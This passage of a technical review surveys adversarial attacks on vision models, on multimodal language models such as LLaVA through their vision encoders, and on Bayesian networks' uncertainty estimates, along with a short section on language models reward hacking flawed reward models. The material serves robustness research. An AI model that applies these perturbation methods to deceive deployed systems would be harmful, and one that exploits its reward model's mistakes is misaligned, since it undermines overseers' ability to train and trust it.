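At a training temperature of 100, PGD lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while the Carlini-Wagner attack found adversarial examples for more than half of the images within the same budget. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 37%. Gradient masking probably explains the PGD figure, since a network trained with its logits divided by 100 tends to learn very large logits. Xuan and colleagues attribute the result to a weakness of PGD, which lacks a clear direction when all the wrong classes are about equally far away. They concede that the networks are not robust to targeted attacks, in which the attacker provides that direction by picking one wrong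 class.

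## Attacks that carry over between models with a common feature extractor

If the weakness lies in the features, an attack that disrupts a feature extractor should work against any head placed on it, including heads the attacker has never seen. This has become easier to test because developers often take a large public vision model, trained on general images, and add a small head for their own task. Many systems therefore share one extractor, usually called a backbone or encoder.

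### Attacking the features without the head

An ordinary white-box attack follows the gradient of a loss back through the head and then through the extractor. A feature attack leaves out the head. The attacker computes the clean image's feature vector once, then searches for a permitted perturbation that turns the features away from it:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \cos\left(h(x+\delta) - \mu,\; h(x) - \mu\right).$$

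The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The vector $\mu$ is the average of the features over a sample of training images. Subtracting it matters when all the features lie far from the origin on the same side. For example, features of (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after we subtract an average of (10, 0) the cosine is −1. PGD can carry out the search, and it needs the extractor's weights but not labels, a head or any knowledge of the task.

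Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, ran this attack on DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels. They froze the extractor and trained two heads on it, one to classify images and one to assign a class to every region of an image (segmentation). The perturbations changed pixel values by about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255 on average (root mean square).

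| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Through the classification head | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Through the segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2 |
| On the features alone | 0.1% | 11.6 |

The feature attack did almost as much damage to each task as the attack designed for that task. On a larger version of DINOv2, it did slightly more damage to segmentation, lowering the score to 7.5, compared with 8.9 for the attack through the segmentation head. Some attacks carry over only partly, even when models share an extractor. The attack through the segmentation head left the classifier with 40.6% accuracy, presumably because the two heads rely on partly different aspects of the features.

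The attack's effect also depends on which layer it targets. When Pulfer and colleagues perturbed a summary vector at the last of the network's twelve layers, accuracy fell to 7.5%, but it was 91.1% when they perturbed the same vector at the sixth layer. They don't explain the difference, but in practice an attacker does best to target the layer whose output the head uses.

Two of their other tests are closer to a Gaussian-process head, because they rely on similarity between feature vectors. One was image retrieval, which ranks stored photographs by how similar their features are to a query's. On easy queries, a standard measure of ranking quality fell from 82.1 to 0.6. The other used CLIP, which maps images and text into one feature space and can classify a photograph by finding the class description with the most similar features. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 0.03%. Comparing features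 by similarity didn't protect either system's answers, but neither system reported any uncertainty.

A head that did report it might have caught many of these images, because the objective only rewards moving features away from their clean position, and they need not end up near another class. In the earlier Gaussian process example, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 4 on a single feature, an attack that pushes the cat's feature to 8 makes a linear head very confident of "dog". The Gaussian process has a mean near 0 and a variance near 1 there, so it would reject the image. An attacker who expects such a head would instead use the matching objective of Sabour and colleagues, which pulls the features towards those of a real image from another class.

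An attacker may also want the system to refuse inputs. Pulfer and colleagues describe a 2023 attack by Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley that makes ordinary images look out-of-distribution to a vision model. A system that refuses out-of-distribution inputs then stops working, whatever its task.

### When the head is a language model

In a multimodal language model, everything after the feature extractor is in effect a very large head. A vision encoder turns the image into feature vectors, a small projector maps these into the language model's input space, and the language model writes an answer. Attacks from 2023 and 2024 targeted the visual features of such systems. AttackVLM, for example, shifted the single vector that CLIP uses to summarise an image. Multimodal models mostly use a different output, the patch tokens, which are separate feature vectors for small squares of the image.

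Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, targeted the patch tokens directly and tested the attack on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on OpenFlamingo. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. With a budget of 4/255, VEAttack lowered the average score from 104.8 to 5.8, while AttackVLM lowered it to 21.2 and VT-Attack, a 2024 method, to 18.0.

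The attack doesn't use the language model, so the same attacked images can be used against any system with the same encoder. At a budget of 8/255, images computed using only CLIP lowered LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 3.7 and OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 3.6, although the two have different language models.

Mei and colleagues also give a short argument for why the disturbance gets through. If the projector is a matrix $W$ whose smallest singular value is $\sigma_{\min}$, then a change $\Delta z$ in the features changes the language model's input by at least

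$$\|W \Delta z\| \ge \sigma_{\min} \|\Delta z\|.$$

This resembles the lower distance bound that SNGP imposes on its extractor. A projector that keeps different images apart also keeps an attacked image apart from its original. The bound guarantees that the language model's input changes, but not that its answer becomes wrong. LLaVA-1.5 also replaces the matrix with a small non-linear network.

The language model did make some difference. Average accuracy on questions about images fell by 75.7% on TextVQA, where the answer is usually written in the picture, but by only 45.2% on VQAv2, a more general set. Mei and colleagues found that the model attends more to the user's words when it answers a question than when it writes a caption. Some of the remaining accuracy probably comes from guessing. When Pulfer and colleagues tested another model, PaliGemma, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on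 yes/no questions and from 76.9% to 41.6% on questions with less predictable answers.

An attacker who uses the whole model can still do better. On LLaVA's captions, the feature attack at 4/255 lowered the score to 7.1. A single white-box attack lowered it only to 13.1, but a sequence of white-box attacks that took about five times as long lowered it to 3.1. Robustness to a feature attack is therefore only an upper bound on robustness to an attacker who also knows the head.

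### Transfer follows the vision encoder

The complementary experiment keeps the type of language model fixed and changes the encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) combined LLaVA's language model with different vision encoders, attacked each complete system, and tested the attacked images on the others. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reports the same measurements.

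The comparison has four encoders. The first is ordinary CLIP. FARE is a version of CLIP that its developers trained further on attacked images while keeping its features close to the original ones. The other two, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, went through adversarial training on a very large collection of images and captions from the web. The table gives caption scores at a budget of 8/255:

| Images attacked on | Tested on CLIP | Tested on FARE | Tested on AdvXL-H | Tested on AdvXL-G |
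|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 126 | 118 | 108 | 110 |
| CLIP | 2 | 114 | 108 | 110 |
| FARE | 45 | 19 | 105 | 105 |
| AdvXL-H | 112 | 97 | 44 | 95 |
| AdvXL-G | 114 | 100 | 93 | 47 |

Each attack did by far the most damage to the encoder it was computed on, except that images attacked on FARE also badly damaged CLIP. Images attacked on the CLIP system hardly affected the other three systems, even though the attack had followed gradients through the same kind of language model. Malik and colleagues conclude that transfer depends mainly on the vision encoder and little on the shared language model.

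For these measurements, they fine-tuned the whole language model separately with each encoder, so the four systems' language models started with the same weights but ended with different ones. They also report that attacks transfer strongly between the two AdvXL encoders. But on captions, images attacked on AdvXL-H lowered AdvXL-G's score by 15 points and FARE's by 21, so the drop was no larger within the AdvXL family than outside it.

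Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, kept the same projector and language model weights and changed only the encoder. Attacks computed with ordinary CLIP transferred weakly to robustly trained encoders. Sharing the projector and language model is therefore not enough to make an attack carry over.

Malik and colleagues also tested systems that combine two encoders. At an attack budget of 4/255, the caption score was 93 with AdvXL-G alone, 12 with CLIP alone, and 18 with both. Pairing AdvXL-G with FARE gave 65, close to the 61 for FARE alone. The attacker only has to disturb the weaker encoder's features, and the language model had not learned to ignore them. A head that measured whether the two encoders agreed might detect such an attack, but these systems did not have one.

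### Adversarial training on fragile features

A powerful enough head might learn to cope with disturbed features. Malik and colleagues tried this by adversarially training LLaVA while it learned to follow instructions. At every update, a three-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255 perturbed the images, and training then adjusted the projector and the language model. The vision encoder stayed frozen in the main experiments.

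They compared two encoders of the same size. One was ordinary CLIP. The other, AdvXLCLIP-L, had the same kind of web-scale adversarial training as the AdvXL models but no later training on ImageNet. The attacks in the last two columns had a budget of 8/255 and combined several runs against different reference answers:

| Encoder and training | Clean captions | Clean question accuracy | Attacked captions | Attacked question accuracy |
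|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary | 100.3 | 54.5% | 1.1 | 0% |
| CLIP, adversarial | 54.8 | 36.5% | about 0 | 0% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, ordinary | 96.1 | 51.9% | 41.6 | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial | 92.1 | 49.4% | 43.5 | 30.2% |

With CLIP as the encoder, adversarial training of everything after it nearly halved the caption score on clean images and did not improve the score under attack. Changing the encoder raised the score under attack by about 40 points, and adversarial training of everything after the new encoder then added about 2. This is strong evidence for the feature argument, because the trained part includes a seven-billion-parameter language model and has far more capacity than any head discussed so far.

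Malik and colleagues describe the result as showing that robust visual features are a prerequisite for adversarial training of the multimodal model. But the encoder was frozen, so the result shows only that training the rest of the system failed to compensate for features that could not change. Adversarial training can make CLIP's features more robust when it is allowed to change them, as in FARE, which raises the attacked caption score from 1.1 to 13.0.

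Updating a good encoder did not always help either. When adversarial training also changed AdvXLCLIP-L's weights, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. Malik and colleagues infer that the short second round of training damaged robust features that had taken a much larger dataset to learn.

Not every robust classifier makes a good encoder. A smaller network adversarially trained only on ImageNet scored 7.3 on captioning under attack, below FARE, and 54.3 without an attack. To predict such failures with little computation, Malik and colleagues fitted a linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's and tested whether the mapped features still matched the right text under attack. Encoders adversarially trained on images and captions did much better on this test than those trained only to classify, and the full systems ranked in the same order. A robust encoder also helped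 when they used it in OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model.

A last experiment added random noise to the image before an ordinary CLIP-based model processed it. This recovered much of the performance lost to the attack and only slightly reduced performance on clean images. The average cosine similarity between attacked and clean features rose from 0.53 to 0.71, so the attacked features were less stable than clean ones and the noise partly undid the attack. The defence also worked against an attacker who averaged over many noisy copies, but Malik and colleagues say it doesn't extend to fully adaptive white-box attacks. Here too, the improvement came from changing the features before the language model received them.

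### Weaknesses that robust encoders share

Robust training can give models a new shared weakness. Wang and colleagues attacked systems built on FARE and two similar encoders, TeCoA and SimCLIP, as well as robust image classifiers. They used plain PGD, without techniques for improving transfer, and found that attacks carried over within each group. Two classifiers with the same architecture shared few adversarial examples if only one was robust, while robust classifiers could share more even when their architectures differed.

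A robust target resists many attacks, so a transfer attack can have a low success rate even when the two models have much in common. Wang and colleagues therefore divide that rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target. If a white-box attack fools a robust model on 40% of images and a transfer attack fools it on 20%, the ratio is 0.5. If a white-box attack always fools an ordinary model and the same transferred images fool it 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.2.

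The likely reason for the shared weakness is that robust training removes the fragile features on which networks differ and leaves the ones that matter for the task. An attack must then change features that other robust networks also use. Mei and colleagues saw signs of this when they tracked features during an attack. Perturbations computed on FARE caused large changes in ordinary CLIP's features, while those computed on CLIP barely changed FARE's.

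Transfer between ordinary and robust encoders therefore runs mostly in one direction. In Mei and colleagues' tests with LLaVA at a budget of 8/255, the caption scores were:

| Images attacked on | Tested on CLIP | Tested on TeCoA | Tested on FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

Images attacked on CLIP barely affected FARE, so a defender who tested only with those would wrongly conclude that FARE was almost immune. Images attacked on TeCoA did more damage to FARE than images attacked on FARE itself, so the feature attack on FARE was far from the strongest one available. In Bradshaw's FGSM results, a transfer attack also beat the direct one.

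The extent of the shared weakness is less certain. FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP are versions of the same CLIP network, so their common origin could explain some of the transfer between them. The AdvXL encoders have a different origin, and images attacked on FARE lowered their caption scores by only 3 to 6 points. An attack transferred between the two AdvXL encoders did about a quarter as much damage as a direct attack. The results for robust classifiers with different architectures suggest that robust training also contributes to transfer, but the captioning results suggest that its contribution is sometimes small.

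### Why attacks often fail to carry over

Poor transfer between two models can result from the attack as well as from the models. For example, the attack may stop just past the decision boundary, as the Carlini-Wagner attack did in Bradshaw's tests.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, give the most systematic measurements among the other studies. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images, covering every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They then used each detector to make adversarial versions of 2,000 manipulated images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested these on all the other detectors.

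On average, AutoAttack examples fooled another detector 7.2% of the time. A variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack reached 19.5% within the same budget. Its examples had to cross the decision boundary by a set margin and still work when the image was slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled and made noisy. Either requirement could explain the higher rate, because the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

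Attacks transferred more often between similar detectors. With AutoAttack, sharing an architecture raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. With the Carlini-Wagner variant, the largest effects came from sharing a kind of pretraining (21 points) and sharing training data (19 points). These results are evidence that similar training produces similar weaknesses, but they don't directly test a common feature extractor, because no two detectors had the same final weights.

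The risk can also be high when the average success rate is low. Mamede and colleagues measured how often at least one attacked version of an image fooled the target, using only source detectors that had a different architecture from the target and lacked its full set of manipulated training images. With 30 or 40 such detectors and two attacks, each image had 60 or 80 attacked versions. At least one succeeded 64.5% of the time. An attacker with only one attempt can't reach this rate without knowing in advance which source to use, but one who can submit many versions might come close.

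The effect of separate training shows most clearly in an experiment by Pulfer and colleagues. They computed feature attacks on three public extractors, then tried the images on versions of the same extractors adapted to ImageNet. One kind of adaptation, LoRA, leaves the original weights in place and trains small additions to some layers. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. The table gives the accuracy that remained on ten easily distinguished classes:

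| Extractor | Not adapted | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

The attack still worked after small changes to the extractor but mostly failed after large ones. This doesn't make the fully fine-tuned networks robust, since an attacker with their weights could run the same attack on them. The table shows that a transfer test can mislead when a new head comes with a newly trained extractor, as in Bradshaw's hybrids.

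Transfer can also appear low because the search is weak or the distortion budget is tight. Pulfer and colleagues found little transfer between separately trained extractors at their usual distortion. When they allowed about two and a half times as much, PGD attacks made on an extractor called iBOT reduced the accuracy of another, MSN, from 86% on clean images to 75%. At the same distortion, a method designed for transfer, which varies the image during the search, reduced it to 18%. Most of the apparent isolation between these two extractors was therefore due to the limitations of PGD.

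Wang and colleagues warn that a perturbation budget of 16/255, a common choice in transfer studies, may spoil the image, so that many models fail without sharing any particular weakness. They prefer a budget of 4/255, or attacks that must produce one chosen wrong answer, because general damage to the image would rarely produce that answer. The warning applies to Mei and colleagues, who used 16/255 in their tests on models with other encoders. Images attacked on FARE lowered the caption score of one such model, MiniGPT-4, from 96.7 to 8.9. Images attacked on CLIP with the same budget lowered it only to 55.2, so the size of the perturbation can't be the whole explanation.

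### Reward models with a common origin

A related problem arises outside image classification with reward models, which score a language model's answers. Training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, so it can learn to exploit a systematic mistake in the reward model. One proposed defence is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree, using disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

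Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. In one, all the members started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. In the other, each member started from a separately pretrained model. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the ensembles with separately pretrained members protected better against reward hacking. Neither kind eliminated it, because all the members made similar mistakes on some kinds of answers.

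This finding agrees with the image results in that models with a common origin make errors that are less independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. But the attack is very different, because the language model has no perturbation budget and can rewrite its whole answer, which may end up far from anything in the reward models' training data. The reward models also learned from the same human preferences, and a shared mistake could come from those data as easily as from the pretrained features. The finding therefore gives little evidence about whether a small change to an input would fool every reward model at once.

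### A test that changes only the head

The experiments above support the claim that attacks transfer between models that share features, but none of them places a Bayesian or Gaussian-process head on the shared extractor, so they don't measure what a probabilistic head would add. A direct test would freeze one extractor, fit a softmax head, a Bayesian linear head and a Gaussian-process head to the same feature vectors, and try the attacks made against each head on the other two.

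With two classes and the same trained weights, the softmax head and the Laplace version of the Bayesian linear head have exactly the same adversarial examples, so part of the result is already known. The Gaussian-process head can give different labels, so its robust accuracy has to be measured experimentally.

The choice of attacks would decide how informative the test is. Examples that stop just past the softmax boundary could flatter the Gaussian process, because they tend to lie in the gap between the classes, where its variance can be high enough to trigger a refusal. A fair comparison needs at least three kinds of attack:

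- a white-box attack on each head that works on the logits or on the means of the latent functions, so that saturated probabilities don't hide the gradient;
- a version that must also keep the head's uncertainty below its refusal threshold;
- a feature attack that ignores the heads and matches the features of a real image from another class.

The thresholds should make every head refuse the same share of clean images, for instance 5%. Otherwise, a head could look safer merely because it refuses more images overall. The main measurement is the share of attacked images on which a head gives a wrong answer without refusing.

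The test also needs a control that changes only the extractor. The experimenter would train a second extractor of the same design from a different random start, give it the same kind of softmax head, and try the first system's adversarial examples on it. If attacks transfer easily between heads but not between extractors, the features are the main source of the weakness. If the Gaussian-process head rejects most of the transferred images and also withstands attacks designed against it, the results would provide the evidence for probabilistic heads that Bradshaw's experiments could not.

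A frozen extractor may seem an unfair test of SNGP and DUE, which constrain the extractor to make distances in feature space more informative. Running the test on both an ordinary extractor and a constrained one, with all three heads each time, would address this. If the softmax head did as well as the Gaussian process on the constrained extractor, any improvement would be due to the constraint.

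## Which robustness claims survived stronger attacks

A defence may survive an attack because the attack was flawed. Feng and colleagues checked for this in Bayesian neural networks. They looked for papers that claimed robustness, had public code and had not yet been refuted, and found four. The code for all four contained mistakes that weakened the attacks. Two of the papers were by Carbone's and Bortolussi's teams. In the third, *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021) added a training penalty meant to make the network less sensitive. In the fourth, *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) used uncertainty to flag attacked photographs.

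The largest drop came on MNIST, where Feng's team repaired the attack on Carbone's and Bortolussi's networks:

| Inference method | Clean accuracy | FGSM, reported | FGSM, re-tested | PGD, reported | PGD, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 95.9% | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Variational inference fits a simple distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, to the true posterior.

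The corrected code probably doesn't account for the whole drop. Carbone and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.1 and 15 PGD steps, while the re-test used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps. Ordinary networks also fail almost completely at 0.3. The re-test therefore shows that these Bayesian networks can't withstand the standard MNIST attack, but not how much of the 97% would remain at the original budget.

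### Three mistakes in the attack code

All four implementations applied the softmax function twice. A Bayesian network averages the probabilities of its sampled networks, so its output has already been through a softmax. Standard attack packages expect logits and apply a softmax of their own. With two classes, if the model gives the correct class probability $p$, the attack's loss function works with

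$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2p-1)}},$$

which always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference between the logits shrinks as well:

| True probability of the correct class | Probability after a second softmax | Slope, softmax once | Slope, softmax twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.014 |

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, which the second softmax doesn't change when there are two classes, so a smaller slope alone does little to weaken these attacks. It can matter when the attack sums gradients from several networks, because the second softmax changes their relative weights, or when the gradient is already close to the smallest number a computer can store.

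Gradients also rounded to zero in Carbone's and Bortolussi's networks, because their logits were very large. If the correct class's logit is 200 higher than the other class's, the other class has a probability of about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in single-precision arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack doesn't change the image. Dividing the logits by 100 reduces the difference to 2. The correct class then has a probability of 0.88, and the slope of the loss is 0.12, which is large enough for the attack to use. Feng's team computed adversarial examples on networks rescaled this way, then tested them on the original networks.

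The third mistake was to average the gradients of the individual networks' losses instead of attacking the averaged prediction. If network $s$ gives the correct class probability $p_s$, the two gradients are

$$-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\nabla p_s}{p_s} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{\sum_s \nabla p_s}{\sum_s p_s}.$$

The first divides each network's contribution by its own $p_s$, so the networks that are already wrong get the most weight. Suppose that, with two classes, network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 and networks B and C each give it 0.90, for an average of 0.60. Raising one input value by one unit raises A's logit for the correct class by 1 and lowers B's and C's by 1. The averaged gradients have a weight of 0.99 on A and only 0.10 on each of the others, so the attack lowers the value. This makes A even more wrong, but after a change of two units the average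 probability of the correct class has risen to 0.66. The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss gives B and C more weight, so the attack raises the value instead. Raising it by two units lowers the average to 0.39, and the attack succeeds.

The vanishing-gradient theorem is about the first of these two gradients. In the idealised limit, every sampled network gives the same probability at a data point, so the two gradients are equal and the theorem covers both. In finite networks, the sampled probabilities differ, and an attacker can follow the second gradient even where the first has cancelled out.

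### Mistakes specific to one paper

Zhang, Hua and colleagues' code computed each gradient on a single, randomly chosen network. It also used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, when the whole budget was less than 1, so each step moved every pixel to one end of its permitted range and the attack could never use values in between. Feng and colleagues ran the original and corrected attacks at the same budget, so the difference in accuracy shows the effect of the mistakes. At a budget of 0.16, where the 2021 paper had claimed the greatest benefit, correcting the attack lowered accuracy from 11.4% to 4.2% under PGD and from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM. At 0.3, it lowered accuracy under PGD from 3.6% to 0.04%.

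Smith and Gal tested whether a dropout network could tell attacked pictures of cats and dogs from clean ones and from ones with random noise. Two more bugs distorted that comparison. First, the network's normalisation layers were still in training mode, so they rescaled activity using the average and spread of the current batch. Because the clean, attacked and noisy pictures went through in separate batches, the network could pick up differences between the groups that a single picture would not reveal. Second, the code clipped the noisy pictures' pixel values, which ran up to 255, to the range from 0 to 1. This made all the noisy pictures look much the same, and the network was very certain about them.

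Under the original ten-step attack, which targeted only the label, uncertainty was no better than chance at detecting attacked images once the bugs were fixed, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. Feng's team then attacked the network with dropout switched off and started a second attack, on its uncertainty, from the result. The combined attack reduced accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

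### Four Bayesian methods against an ordinary network

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks, so that their conclusions would not depend on other people's code. They compared HMC, dropout and two kinds of variational inference, one that approximates the distribution over weights and a newer one that approximates the distribution over the functions the network computes. Each attack step used ten networks drawn from the posterior, and each final prediction averaged 100. The budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy for a small convolutional network on the first two datasets and for a larger one, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10:

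| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, FGSM | FashionMNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4% | 0.6% | 32.8% | 6.7% | – | – |
| Dropout | 10.2% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 5.4% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Variational, weights | 2.6% | 0.6% | 14.0% | 5.5% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Variational, functions | 41.9% | 0.6% | 23.9% | 5.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 37.2% | 1.1% | 34.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

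Under PGD, no Bayesian method did meaningfully better than the ordinary network, and all of them did slightly worse on MNIST and FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian networks had an advantage of up to 20 percentage points under FGSM, but it disappeared under PGD.

These budgets are large enough to make every undefended network fail, so the table might not show a modest benefit at smaller ones. Feng's team repeated the tests over a range of smaller budgets. Robust accuracy at those budgets varied a lot with the random seed and training settings, and Bayesian networks had no marked advantage. In a 2021 Oxford thesis, Arno Blaas had already compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST and found no difference in robustness.

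### Whether the networks flagged their own mistakes

A Bayesian network that misclassifies attacked images could still be useful if it were uncertain about them. Feng and colleagues tested this on sets of half clean and half attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain images, from 0% to 99% of the set in steps of 1%, and measured accuracy on the rest each time. They call the average of these results the average selective accuracy.

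If the model gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong, a detector that refuses at random scores 50%. A perfect detector refuses the attacked images first, so after it has refused a fraction $r$ of all images, up to one half, accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$. The average over all refusal rates is

$$\int_0^{0.5} \frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr + 0.5 = 0.5\ln 2 + 0.5 \approx 0.847.$$

The worst possible detector refuses all the clean images first and scores 15.3%. Feng and colleagues give the limits as 87.5% and 12.5% because they assume accuracy changes linearly.

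Their strongest attack, PGD+, first spends 40 steps on changing the label and then 40 on reducing the uncertainty, all within the usual budget. The scores were:

| Method | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | FashionMNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% | – |
| Dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| Variational, weights | 35.3% | 20.3% | 30.7% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
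| Variational, functions | 38.8% | 17.5% | 30.9% | 24.2% | 20.1% |

The three approximate methods did far worse than chance, meaning they were typically more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. Plain PGD caused this even though it targets only the label, because it keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, which also makes the model more confident in the wrong class. FGSM was too weak to have this effect, and every method still scored above 60% under it.

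Feng and colleagues write that all the methods fail and come close to the theoretical minimum. That is true of the approximate methods but not of HMC on MNIST, which scored 60.2%, a bit less than a third of the way from a random detector to a perfect one. On FashionMNIST, HMC did worse than chance. The comparison also lacks an ordinary network, so we can't tell whether any of the Bayesian methods flagged attacks better than plain softmax confidence would have.

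In another test, half of the images came from a different dataset, such as clothing mixed in with handwritten digits, and the attack lowered the model's uncertainty about those images. The model should refuse the clothing, but under PGD it mostly refused the digits. The approximate methods scored between 15% and 21%, and all of them scored close to the theoretical minimum on CIFAR-10 mixed with house numbers. HMC scored 47% on MNIST and 45% on FashionMNIST, slightly worse than chance. Feng and colleagues say no earlier work had attacked Bayesian networks in this way.

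### What is left of the case for exact inference

HMC, the closest available method to exact inference, gave the best uncertainty under attack in nearly every comparison. Advocates of Bayesian methods would expect this if crude approximations of the posterior are what make other Bayesian methods fail. However, HMC's accuracy under PGD on MNIST was only 0.6%.

The evidence on uncertainty comes from one small architecture with about 100,000 weights. To save memory, Feng's team trained the HMC network on only 10,000 MNIST images, which could also have affected its uncertainty. Even without an attack, its predictions were less confident than those of the other methods. The paper also reports the network's clean accuracy inconsistently, as 99.3% in the results and about 96% in the description of the training. The 60% figure is only an upper bound on what would remain after a determined attack.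 PGD+ was not always the strongest attack available, since plain PGD did more damage to the dropout network on MNIST.

The critics object to the experiments and not to the vanishing-gradient theorem. A later revision of the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues still reports a large advantage for Bayesian networks on MNIST. These figures are for a network with one hidden layer and a budget of 0.1:

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
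|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |

On FashionMNIST, with a budget of 0.05, HMC kept 63.9% under PGD and the ordinary network 41.0%.

A gap of 53 points under PGD on MNIST is hard to dismiss, and Feng's re-test at 0.3 doesn't directly contradict it. But the revised paper still defines its attacks by the average of the individual gradients of 50 sampled networks, and it runs PGD for only 15 steps. The result would be much more convincing if it held against an attack on the averaged prediction, with the same networks and budget.

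Even if the advantage survived, averaging might not be the cause. The HMC network was seven points less accurate on clean data, and smoother functions are often less accurate and harder to attack. Feng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Blaas and Roberts in which a narrow prior on the weights made a Bayesian network more robust but left it unable to fit the data. An ordinary network with equally small weights would be a useful control.

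### Later attacks on Bayesian uncertainty

Independent work from 2025 supports the critics. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, designed attacks that can push any average over the model's predictions towards a chosen target $G$. If $\mu(x')$ is that average for the altered input $x'$, the attack minimises $\|\mu(x') - G\|^2$, whose gradient is

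$$2\,(\mu(x') - G)^\top\, \nabla\mu(x').$$

Both factors are averages over the posterior, and the attacker has to estimate them from samples. Using the same samples for both would correlate their random errors and bias the estimate, so Arce's team draws a separate set for each. To make a model uncertain about a digit, the attacker sets the target to a probability of 0.1 for every class.

They tried this on a network trained with variational inference on MNIST, with letters from another dataset as the unfamiliar inputs. The budget was an $L_2$ distance of 0.5, or about 0.018 per pixel when spread evenly. Within that budget, the attack raised the entropy of ordinary digits so much that entropy became nearly useless for recognising unfamiliar images. Making the model certain about letters was harder, but at the same budget this attack also removed most of the difference in entropy between letters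 and digits. The network had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each, so the experiment is weak evidence about large models.

Arce and colleagues also attacked a network that predicted a wine's quality from 11 chemical measurements. The network had only three hidden neurons, and they had sampled its posterior with a self-tuning form of HMC. They altered one wine's measurements by a total distance of 0.7, which raised the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9. This was regression on a small tabular dataset, but it is another case in which careful sampling of the posterior failed to stop an attack.

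*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes the inherent robustness of Bayesian models as an early hope that later findings did not support, and cites PGD+ as part of the evidence. It proposes modeling the attacker explicitly, either during training or when a suspicious input arrives, because a posterior over weights contains no information about attackers.

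### Error-correcting output codes

Other researchers have tried to get more reliable probabilities from the output layer without Bayesian inference. *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Verma and Swami, 2019) assigns each class a codeword, which is a string of bits, and trains an ensemble to predict the bits. The model predicts the class whose codeword best matches the output. If no codeword matches well, the probabilities are spread out, indicating uncertainty.

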